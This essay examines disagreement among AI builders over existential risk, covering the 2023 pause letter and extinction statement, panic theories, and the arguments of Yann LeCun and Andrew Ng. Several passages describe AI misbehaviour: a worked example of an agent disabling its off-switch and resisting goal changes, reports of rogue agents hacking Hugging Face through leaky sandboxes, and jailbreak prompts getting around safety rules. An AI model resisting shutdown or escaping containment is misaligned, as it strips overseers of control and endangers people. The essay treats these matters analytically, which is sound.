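# Disagreement among AI builders about catastrophic risk, and what it shows

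## The alarm, the dissent and two sceptical explanations

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence say it could cause human extinction, while others with equally good credentials call that claim false or absurd. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, while LeCun argues that the danger is imaginary.

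Much public discussion overlooks the disagreement among AI builders, the people who research, develop or direct the development of AI systems in companies and universities. People who worry about AI often say that its makers are worried too, and people who do not worry reply that the makers have frightened themselves or are promoting their product. Both sides assume a unified insider alarm, which is the claim that AI builders broadly agree that AI may cause a catastrophe. This impression of unity formed over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023.

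### How the alarm came to look united

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They asked whether machines should spread propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and also, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models, and the signers replied that this point had arrived.

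The letter has 31,810 signatures, though the institute invites any reader to add one. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, reported in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that he signed on 29 March. Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, a report for The New York Times, noted that few people from the leading laboratories had signed. So in March the alarm came largely from outside the leading companies, which were its target.

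That changed in May, when Hinton left Google so that, he said, he could speak more freely about the harms AI might do. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio shortened his own forecasts the same year. Because both men had helped make the technology, their change of mind carried more weight than a warning from a lifelong critic would have.

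On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose remarked that it was odd for the executives to be racing to build a technology while telling governments to regulate it.

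Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told Roose that he had wanted a text short enough to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and the remedies. He thought a list of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and he hoped to correct the belief that the field contained just a handful of "doomers". The list of signatories is good evidence against that belief, because it shows that the worry reaches far beyond a fringe. But it can't show how common the worry is, because nobody recorded who read the statement and declined to sign.

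The center's publicity was less cautious. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) began "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the text beneath described a "historic coalition" of experts. The dissent was on record from the first day, but in a list of notable signatories further down, where few readers would look for it. There the center added that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, was the best known of the absentees.

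### The alarm as a panic

Anyone who thinks the alarm is mistaken still has to explain why so many accomplished people raise it. One possible explanation is that the alarm is a panic. Sociologists have spent half a century refining models of panic, which explain public fear by social processes rather than by the size of the danger.

Stanley Cohen gave the term moral panic its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to seaside disturbances involving two British youth groups, the mods and the rockers. The sociologist David Garland quotes the core of Cohen's account in *On the concept of moral panic* (2008). A condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures, the authorities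 find a way to cope, and the matter then fades or changes form. The "folk devils" of Cohen's title are the targets of the outrage.

In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this narrative into five criteria:

- concern: heightened anxiety about some conduct or event
- hostility towards the people held responsible
- consensus: wide agreement that the threat is real and serious
- disproportion: more concern than a realistic appraisal would support
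- volatility: a sudden rise, and often an equally sudden fall

Disproportion is the most important part of the argument and the hardest to establish. Garland observes that disputes about it tend to stay unresolved when they concern a potential threat rather than a count of past events. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, insists that researchers can measure it, and offers the American fear of LSD in the 1960s as proof. The press reported that the drug damaged chromosomes on the strength of one shoddy study and paid far less attention to the later refutation, while alcohol, which does injure fetuses, caused no comparable outcry. The case is persuasive, but the method requires comparing the fear with a record of harm, and there would be no such record for human extinction.

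*Policing the Crisis* (1978), by Stuart Hall and his colleagues, also makes consensus part of its definition of a moral panic, in which experts perceive the threat in nearly identical terms and appear to talk "with one voice". AI builders disagree about the threat, but Garland would hesitate to rule out a panic for that reason alone, since he finds that unanimous reactions have become rare and that dissenters now contest most alarms in public.

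Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, narrows the idea to periods when intense worry about a particular technology grips the general population. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children in her study were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Most parents today would be pleased to find a child listening to a radio play. Orben describes a cycle of four stages. First, a society starts to worry about a new technology. Second, politicians take up the worry, sometimes for their own gain, and ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. Fourth, their results come too slowly to guide policy, and the worry moves on to a newer technology.

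Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most anticipatory regulation, calls the same kind of episode a technopanic in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley applied the word to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) and described 2023 and the first months of 2024 as "banner years" for technopanic.

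Thierer's account also relies on threat inflation, a concept from the study of foreign policy. Cramer and Thrall (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Their main case is the Bush administration's campaign for the invasion of Iraq. Sometimes the term implies dishonesty, since officials may gain votes, budgets or influence from public fear. But Cramer and Thrall also describe scholars who blame uncertainty, which pushes leaders to plan for the worst case, and others who blame a nation's picture of itself or ordinary errors of reasoning. One such error is to believe sincerely that whatever serves one's own interest is also good for the country. An executive who overstates or understates the danger of AI is therefore not necessarily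 lying.

### The alarm as advertising

The other sceptical explanation is more recent. In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay about critics who accept companies' claims that an invention will transform society, but predict horrors instead of benefits. Belshaw quotes the central passage in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel wrote that these critics behave as if they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". He called this criti-hype, meaning criticism that relies on hype and also adds to it.

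Vinsel was writing about journalists and academics, not the heads of AI companies. Others applied the idea to talk of extinction, as in Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which discusses the essay. LeCun (2023), himself an AI builder, recommended the essay as an "excellent paper" on 15 February, five weeks before the pause letter.

Most panic models don't easily account for a warning from a builder. The worriers in Orben's cycle are parents, politicians and researchers who study the effects of a technology that other people made. Fear of the unfamiliar could easily explain a parent's alarm, but it is much harder to explain Hinton's that way. It is also difficult to identify a villain. Goode can hardly imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and the obvious candidates in a panic about AI would be the companies, but their chief executives signed the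 warning.

Panic theory does allow insiders some role. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, as summarised in a reference article from EBSCO, distinguish panics that grow from the grass roots from those promoted by interest groups and those engineered by elites. Garland gives a commercial example in which producers of acid house records did their utmost to provoke a moral panic about Ecstasy at raves, because newspaper outrage was free publicity. But the producers wanted other people to condemn their product and did not publicly condemn it themselves.

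Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, call the panic about AI an inverted one. They argue that its main promoters are the executives, chief scientists and major investors of the leading laboratories, and that the feared object is an imagined, hugely capable version of the companies' own software rather than a marginal group of people. They explain the inversion by money. In their view, saying that a technology can destroy civilisation presents it as powerful and inevitable, and therefore valuable, and the executives who say this also want capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, suspects a related motive, which is that fear helps large companies win rules that burden their smaller rivals.

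The criti-hype reading is attractive because it leads us to expect warnings from builders. It works best for people who have AI to sell, and it is less clear how well it explains the warnings of a retired professor who gave up a job at Google to talk about the risks.

### What the builders disagree about, and who they are

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who argue over whether AI poses such a risk are often arguing over different things. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, or what to do about it, and an answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

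Likelihood gets the most attention. A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered some of the better-known estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Amodei between 10% and 25%, and Hinton between 10% and 20%. LeCun gave no number but put the chance well below that of a nuclear holocaust. Median answers in surveys of AI researchers are lower than most of these numbers. The estimates do not all refer to the same event, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

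Two researchers can both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% while one means over the next decade and the other over the next century. Much of the disagreement about timing concerns when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive. LeCun said in 2024 that AGI would take years, perhaps decades, and would not arrive as a single event.

A person can accept that AI poses a catastrophic risk and still think other problems should come first. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) treats the problem of making highly capable systems pursue their developers' intended goals as real, unsolved and in need of an eventual answer. Yet it recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, because general intelligence seemed remote. That estimate looks less plausible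 now that AI agents do a growing share of research at the leading companies, but plenty of people hold the same combination of views for other reasons. People can also call the risk a priority and keep building AI, as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did after signing the one-sentence May statement about extinction. The signers of the pause letter, by contrast, had asked for a halt. The May statement contained no probability, date or remedy, so its signers had agreed on little more than that the risk deserved priority.

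"Insider" is an equally loose word. The Center for AI Safety sorted names on the signature page into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It listed Hassabis and Amodei, both chief executives, as scientists, but put Altman among the notable figures, along with Mira Murati (then OpenAI's chief technology officer), Bill Gates and a member of Congress.

A person's job matters more than these labels when judging their testimony. Executives decide what a company builds and stand to gain most if it sells. Staff researchers may see systems long before the public does, but they depend on the company for their pay and may not feel free to talk. Hinton said he left so that he could talk freely. University researchers can usually speak more openly but know less about unreleased systems. Some people belong to two groups. David Silver, for example, signed as both a professor at University College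 London and a member of Google DeepMind. The same distinctions apply to people who did not sign, such as LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time.

The question is whether this division among experts is evidence against the danger, against either of the two sceptical explanations of the alarm, or against none of them.

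## Yann LeCun: the argument that the danger is imaginary

Yann LeCun is the most accomplished AI builder to reject the alarm outright. He pioneered the convolutional neural network, a design that looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image and underlies much of modern computer vision. TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun* recounts that people mocked his ideas about neural networks as fantastical for decades. Then the technology worked, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He deserves a hearing when he disagrees with his peers again because he has already been right against most of his field, though that doesn't mean he is right this time.

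LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He therefore now has a commercial stake in the claim that LLMs will disappoint.

LeCun thinks machines can become more intelligent than people without endangering them. In June 2023 he told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", but he also said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He expects this to take many years and to end well. In his view, a smart machine won't want power unless someone designs it to, and language models can't become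 that smart because they can't plan or foresee what their actions will do. He expects progress to be slow enough for engineers to fix problems as they appear, and he believes the machines that eventually surpass us will have built-in rules they cannot break.

### Intelligence and the wish for power

LeCun told TIME that Hinton had made a simple mistake in assuming that a more intelligent entity would want to take over. He said the most intelligent humans are mostly not the ones who want to lead. He thinks the desire to dominate is specific to social species with hierarchies, because they evolved that way. Orangutans are smart but not social, and have no desire to dominate anybody.

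LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a love of power. But the more careful people who fear an AI takeover base their argument on instrumental convergence instead. This is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because those means help with almost any goal.

Suppose an AI agent's only goal is to deliver a report. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it can disable the switch without making the task harder, its chance is 90%. An agent that always picks the action most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power. The same reasoning favours acquiring money or computing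 power whenever they make success more likely, and stopping people from changing the goal, since an agent with a new goal would stop working on the old one.

Orangutans are an awkward example for LeCun because people could endanger them without wanting to dominate them. They are endangered largely because people want the land under their forests.

The argument holds only if the agent plans ahead, understands that someone could switch it off and has some way to prevent it. Its goal must also contain no reason to leave the switch alone. In the example, a penalty of a tenth of the report's value would be enough to change the agent's choice, because 0.90 minus 0.10 is less than 0.81.

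Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, also dispute how much the thesis proves. In the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one accepts instrumental convergence but thinks it is very weak evidence of danger. The commenter quotes an analysis of an imaginary superintelligent agent with random desires, which tends towards choices that leave less to chance and allow more choices later. This means only that the agent makes such choices more often than it would by picking at random. They could still be unlikely, just as someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but is unlikely to say either.

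That is a good reply to anyone who tries to deduce a catastrophe from logic alone. It is a weaker reply to worries about the agents that companies build, because companies train those agents to finish long tasks rather than giving them random desires, and an agent can't finish a task if it is switched off halfway.

### Why LeCun calls language models a dead end

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. LeCun argues that a system trained this way learns a lot about language but has no reliable grasp of cause and effect, and that it lacks a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A machine with a world model can plan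 by predicting where several series of actions would lead and picking the one that best achieves its goal. At Brown he also called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS".

He also has a mathematical argument, which LeCun (2024) put on a slide for a lecture at Harvard under the claim that such models "are doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

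P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. The slide also says this cannot be fixed without a major redesign. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) traces the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 position paper by LeCun. It accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its conditions.

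One condition is independence, meaning that the chance of a fatal token is the same at every step, whatever came before. LeCun's slides for a seminar at New York University included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption on Lex Fridman's podcast.

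Whether errors are independent matters a lot. If a model writes 100-token answers, and one in twenty has a fifth of its tokens wrong while the rest have no errors, the average error rate is 1% per token. Independent errors at that rate would leave 37% of answers correct, but here 95% are correct. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) defends the formula as an upper limit on success, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. But if that were the only departure from independence, applying the formula to the average error rate would underestimate success, because clustered errors leave more answers with none.

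The formula also assumes that no later token can repair an earlier one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in its formal treatment. But a model that makes a mistake in a calculation can detect it, start again and still get the right answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula fits LLMs badly because they look back over their own output as they write, and cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence.

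Experiments give LeCun some support. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models long, repetitive tasks and found that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones, and that errors built up modestly as the output grew. So a model that simply continues can do worse than the formula predicts. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also derives an exponential decline, but only for reasoning that follows a single path and never backtracks. When the work is split into segments with resets between them, the errors stop accumulating. Programming agents work more like this, because they run their code, read the error messages and try again. LeCun's formula reasonably describes a model that must write a long answer in one go, but it doesn't show that every system built on next-token prediction must fail.

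### Jet engines and hard-wired rules

LeCun often uses aviation to explain why he expects AI to become safe. In Paris in 2023, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects the same of AI. He added that people will be able to switch off the data centre it runs on, and that if a design looks unsafe, "you just don't build it."

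TIME's editors added a note to his version of this comparison, pointing out that the trial and error behind modern air safety had killed thousands of passengers. The industry could learn from those crashes because each one left almost everybody else alive. The two sides disagree about whether the worst AI accident would also leave almost everybody else alive, so the analogy can't settle their dispute.

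No single person decides what to build, either. Another commenter on the LessWrong post objects on economic grounds that protection from extinction is a common good. A company that delays a product bears the full cost of the delay but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so we should expect companies to provide too little safety. Gradual progress gives people time to react to warnings, but a company with a rival close behind may not use that time.

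LeCun's plan for safe machines is what he calls objective-driven AI. Companies today mostly rely on training to make a language model behave. An objective-driven machine would instead check each plan before acting on it. It would use its world model to predict the outcomes of possible plans, and choose one that achieves its objective without breaking any of a set of fixed constraints, or guardrails. LeCun told TIME that such a system could not, "by construction", produce an output that violated its guardrails. He thought designing the guardrails would be somewhat similar to designing laws for people.

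This is a serious proposal, and if it worked, a user could not get the machine to break its rules with a clever prompt. But the machine can only check the outcomes it predicts, so a harmful plan can pass every test if the machine's world model is wrong about what an action will do.

Someone also has to write guardrails that cover everything people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom a LessWrong commenter quotes against LeCun, warns that designers commonly leave something out of the objective, and that the system then often pushes the missing thing to an extreme. A machine told to shorten a hospital's waiting list, with no mention of anyone's health, could simply remove patients from it. Laws have gaps too, but most people share the values behind them and courts can deal with those who don't, whereas nothing in a search for the best permitted plan steers a machine away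 from the gaps.

This design is in some tension with LeCun's confidence that machines won't seek power. Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to a machine that plans towards an objective, which is what he wants to build. A language model that only imitates text has no obvious goal that a shutdown would frustrate. LeCun seems to accept part of this, since, according to The Decoder, he holds that the danger arises only if systems become autonomous. Whether his machine would be safer or more dangerous than an LLM might well depend on the guardrails it is given.

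### The Munk debate

LeCun defended these views at a sold-out Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The resolution was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). Mitchell doubted that anyone would build superhuman AI in the foreseeable future, while LeCun expected it and thought people would keep it under control.

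In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the resolution. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that support then fell by three percentage points, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the contest's rules. That puts final support at about 64%, so nearly two-thirds of the voters still sided with the pair's opponents.

Even the small swing could be due to a difference in who voted, because the voting system failed at the end of the evening and the audience had to vote by email. In a later notice, Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but we can't work out how many did from a net swing, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out.

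### The forecasts and what the models did

During the debate LeCun predicted that LLMs would soon become obsolete. A sympathetic LessWrong commenter called the prediction audacious and added, "We'll see about that." The same year LeCun told TIME that LLMs were an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines, and that nobody would reach human intelligence by making them bigger and training them on more data.

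LLMs did not become obsolete. By late 2026 they were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These results are also evidence against the compounding-error argument. An agent can easily produce 100,000 tokens during a long software task. If each token had an independent chance of ruining the result beyond repair, that chance would have to be below about seven in a million for the agent to succeed even half the time. Agents are much more likely to be making many errors and repairing most of them. Mathematics is an even harder test, because one false step can invalidate a whole proof.

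LeCun's defenders could reply that today's models are no longer the systems he criticised. Developers now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before they reply, and connect them to tools. These changes may amount to part of the "major redesign" he asked for in 2024. But the models still produce one token after another, the feature he had said would make them fail.

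His claims about the physical world have held up better. In Seoul in October 2026, he observed that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). Later that month, he and Randall Balestriero released a study in support of his approach. They say it shows that a small model can form a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). This bears on how best to build AI, but hardly at all on whether AI is dangerous.

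It is too early to judge his longer forecast. At Brown he said that within five years, at best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

### LeCun's position in the autumn of 2026

The failed forecasts did not make LeCun more worried. In an interview Fortune published on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also had "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called the incidents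 "totally preventable". He called Amodei, whom he accuses of exaggerating the danger to get open models banned, "completely deluded".

LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents. But if the agents were only doing what people had asked, that isn't very comforting, because instrumental convergence is a theory about agents that do harm in pursuit of an assigned goal, without rebelling. He also now says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with his assurance in 2023 that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe.

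In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He added that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule people. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also quotes him as saying that today's AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

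Coding and mathematics are a large exception. In May LeCun had told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". He explained in Seoul, according to Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, that next-token prediction excels where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics. That may be true, but his 2024 slide made no such exception. These skills also matter most to people who fear rapid progress, because AI systems are software and a model that programs well can help build its successor.

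Reports of the Seoul event differ on whether LeCun thinks anyone can control today's models. In 박's account, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further) so that they don't give dangerous answers. In 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), he conceded that users can get around a model's safety rules with specially written prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain its behaviour completely. The second account fits better with his 2024 slides, which described LLMs as "not controllable". He again argued for objective-driven systems that check safety constraints before they act. He said that building them would not be simple, but that engineering could solve the problem.

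LeCun's failed forecasts don't undermine his claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, because that claim never depended on LLMs being weak. The claim is, however, a poor answer to instrumental convergence. Objective-driven AI also remains a reasonable research programme, and the slow progress of robots still counts in favour of world models. But he was wrong to reassure people that language models would lead nowhere and that a safer design would replace them before machines became very capable. Companies have instead built capable agents out of language models, which he considers uncontrollable. He told his audience at Brown that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". He would presumably add that any resulting accidents would be a long way from extinction, and his forecasting record doesn't prove him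 wrong about that. But he can no longer argue that the systems are too incompetent for their lack of foresight to matter.

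## Andrew Ng: the argument that fear serves large companies

Andrew Ng also thinks AI will not wipe out humanity, but his case depends less than LeCun's on a theory of how machines work. He says nobody has been able to explain to him how extinction would happen, and that large companies encourage the fear because it could lead to rules that hurt their smaller rivals.

Ng co-founded Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research groups, and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he also co-founded Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, which offer online courses, and taught machine learning to Sam Altman at Stanford. He invests in start-ups through AI Fund.

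### From Mars to science fiction

In February 2015 Ng told a reporter that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He said people might settle Mars one day and pollution might kill many of them, but nobody could do anything useful about that yet. He saw no "realistic path" from the software of the time to software that turned evil, and thought it might take hundreds or thousands of years. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because the best translation systems had read far more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime but still translated worse than people. He repeated the Mars comparison at a conference a year later, where he was more concerned about robots taking jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will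 Take Your Job*).

Ng may well have been right about the algorithms. But the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, appeared only two years after the interview, and the Mars comparison works only if the danger is very far in the future.

After Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, that he respected both men but did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. He promised to consult people who thought it could and to report what he learned.

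Ng talked to Hinton and Bengio. Hinton told him that AI researchers needed a consensus like the one among climate scientists, because outsiders could otherwise pick whichever expert suited them. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* also describes a long discussion of whether chatbots understand what they write. Hinton believed they do. As reported, the two spent more time on what researchers should agree about than on how a catastrophe would unfold.

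In October, Ng (2023) wrote in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that people had described to him scenarios in which terrorists use AI to make a bioweapon, or AI inadvertently drives humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. He found these accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen".

Ng was harsher in an interview with The Australian Financial Review later that month. He accused some large technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction because they wanted to avoid competition from open-source models. He called proposals to license AI "massively, colossally dumb". Hinton replied that his own departure from Google did not fit this theory. Even LeCun was more charitable about motives. VentureBeat reported that he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", although he also accused them of a superiority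 complex.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) accused an "anti-AI coalition" of searching for whatever message would turn people against AI. He cited a large British study in which warnings of extinction mostly failed to alarm the public, while warnings about war and the environment worked better. He also endorsed a White House proposal to stop individual states from restricting AI development. The study slightly weakens his accusation, since anyone who chose messages purely for their effect on the public would have dropped extinction by then. Ng did say that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction.

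On 17 September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction from AI were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He said the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the AI boom to get publicity and influence regulation, and was doing so again.

### Two separate claims

Ng usually claims both that nobody has shown a concrete path from AI to human extinction and that some companies gain from the fear of it. Either claim could be true without the other. Vaccine makers profit from fear of measles, but doctors can explain how measles kills. In 2008 some people feared that a new particle collider near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Nobody could describe a credible way for this to happen, and the laboratory gained nothing from the fear.

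Ng's letter about the anti-AI coalition contains a good example of how to separate the motive for spreading a fear from the question of whether the fear is justified. He writes that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear power. That alone wouldn't tell us whether reactors are safe, so he also points to the millions of early deaths from air pollution that he blames on burning other fuels instead. The second point is what matters for deciding whether to build reactors.

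If an executive offers only personal authority as evidence of danger, a financial interest is a good reason to discount the warning, but it is no reason to discount an argument that anyone can check. The same standard applies to Ng, whose start-ups benefit from free models and light regulation, and who runs a business teaching people about AI. In October 2023 he complained that talk of extinction was putting high school students off AI, and disclosed that the students were taking courses from a company in which AI Fund had invested. His interest doesn't make him wrong. Ng has written that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance should carry the most weight.

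### Does a missing path make a catastrophe unlikely?

Ng says he can't prove that AI won't kill everyone, any more than he can prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He is right that "it could happen" is a poor argument. But we have no evidence of aliens within reach, whereas several companies are openly trying to build machines more capable than people.

It also matters how much detail Ng wants in a concrete path. If it has to name the system, the weapon and the date, almost no future accident would qualify. People who worry about AI often say they would expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which move would beat them. That is a fair reply to a demand for such detail, but it doesn't show that AI will be that much better than us or that it will act against us, and Ng doubts both.

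A more reasonable standard would be a chain of steps, each with a cause that researchers can investigate. Part of such a chain exists. Instrumental convergence explains why an agent might resist being switched off, and researchers can test whether real agents do. Bengio has warned that companies may be creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). The later steps, from resisting shutdown to the death of everyone on Earth, are much less worked out.

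Failing to find a convincing path to catastrophe should lower your estimate of the danger more if people have searched thoroughly. Suppose you start with a 10% probability that the danger is real, and a thorough search would find a convincing path 70% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. If that search finds nothing, your estimate should fall to about 3%. If a more superficial search would find a path only 10% of the time when the danger is real, and still 5% of the time when it isn't, finding nothing should lower your estimate only to about 9.5%.

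The search for ways AI could cause a catastrophe was closer to superficial than thorough in 2023. Bengio admitted in an interview with WNYC Studios that researchers had not sufficiently discussed or studied how things could go wrong. Ng's failure to hear a good account was therefore only weak evidence that none existed. Bengio's admission counts equally against confidence that a catastrophe would happen, because a poorly studied danger doesn't justify a high probability either.

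### One chance in ten million

Ng then produced a path himself. In December 2023 he submitted the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, in which he wrote that he saw no plausible path to extinction. He also proposed a better way to assess such risks, which was to list the steps a catastrophe would need, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. His example was an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years:

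- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. For instance, someone asks it to cut carbon emissions and it decides that killing people is the best way. Ng put this at less than 0.1%.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it. He put this at less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, perhaps by getting access to nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. He put this at less than 1% too.

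The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. At that rate, Ng calculated, we should expect this kind of extinction about once in a billion years. He called the figure a hypothetical illustration of one scenario with debatable assumptions, though he also said he believed the risk of that scenario was "vanishingly small". Constantin instead presents the figure as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction.

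Breaking the risk into steps is useful because it shows exactly where people disagree. The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If one leading system went rogue because of a flaw in the way companies train all of them, the other systems might well have the same flaw, and 1% would be far too low for the second step. Someone who put the first step at 5% and the second at 50%, but kept Ng's figure for the third, would get one in 4,000. To get the total risk, they would have to add the risk from every other route to extinction.

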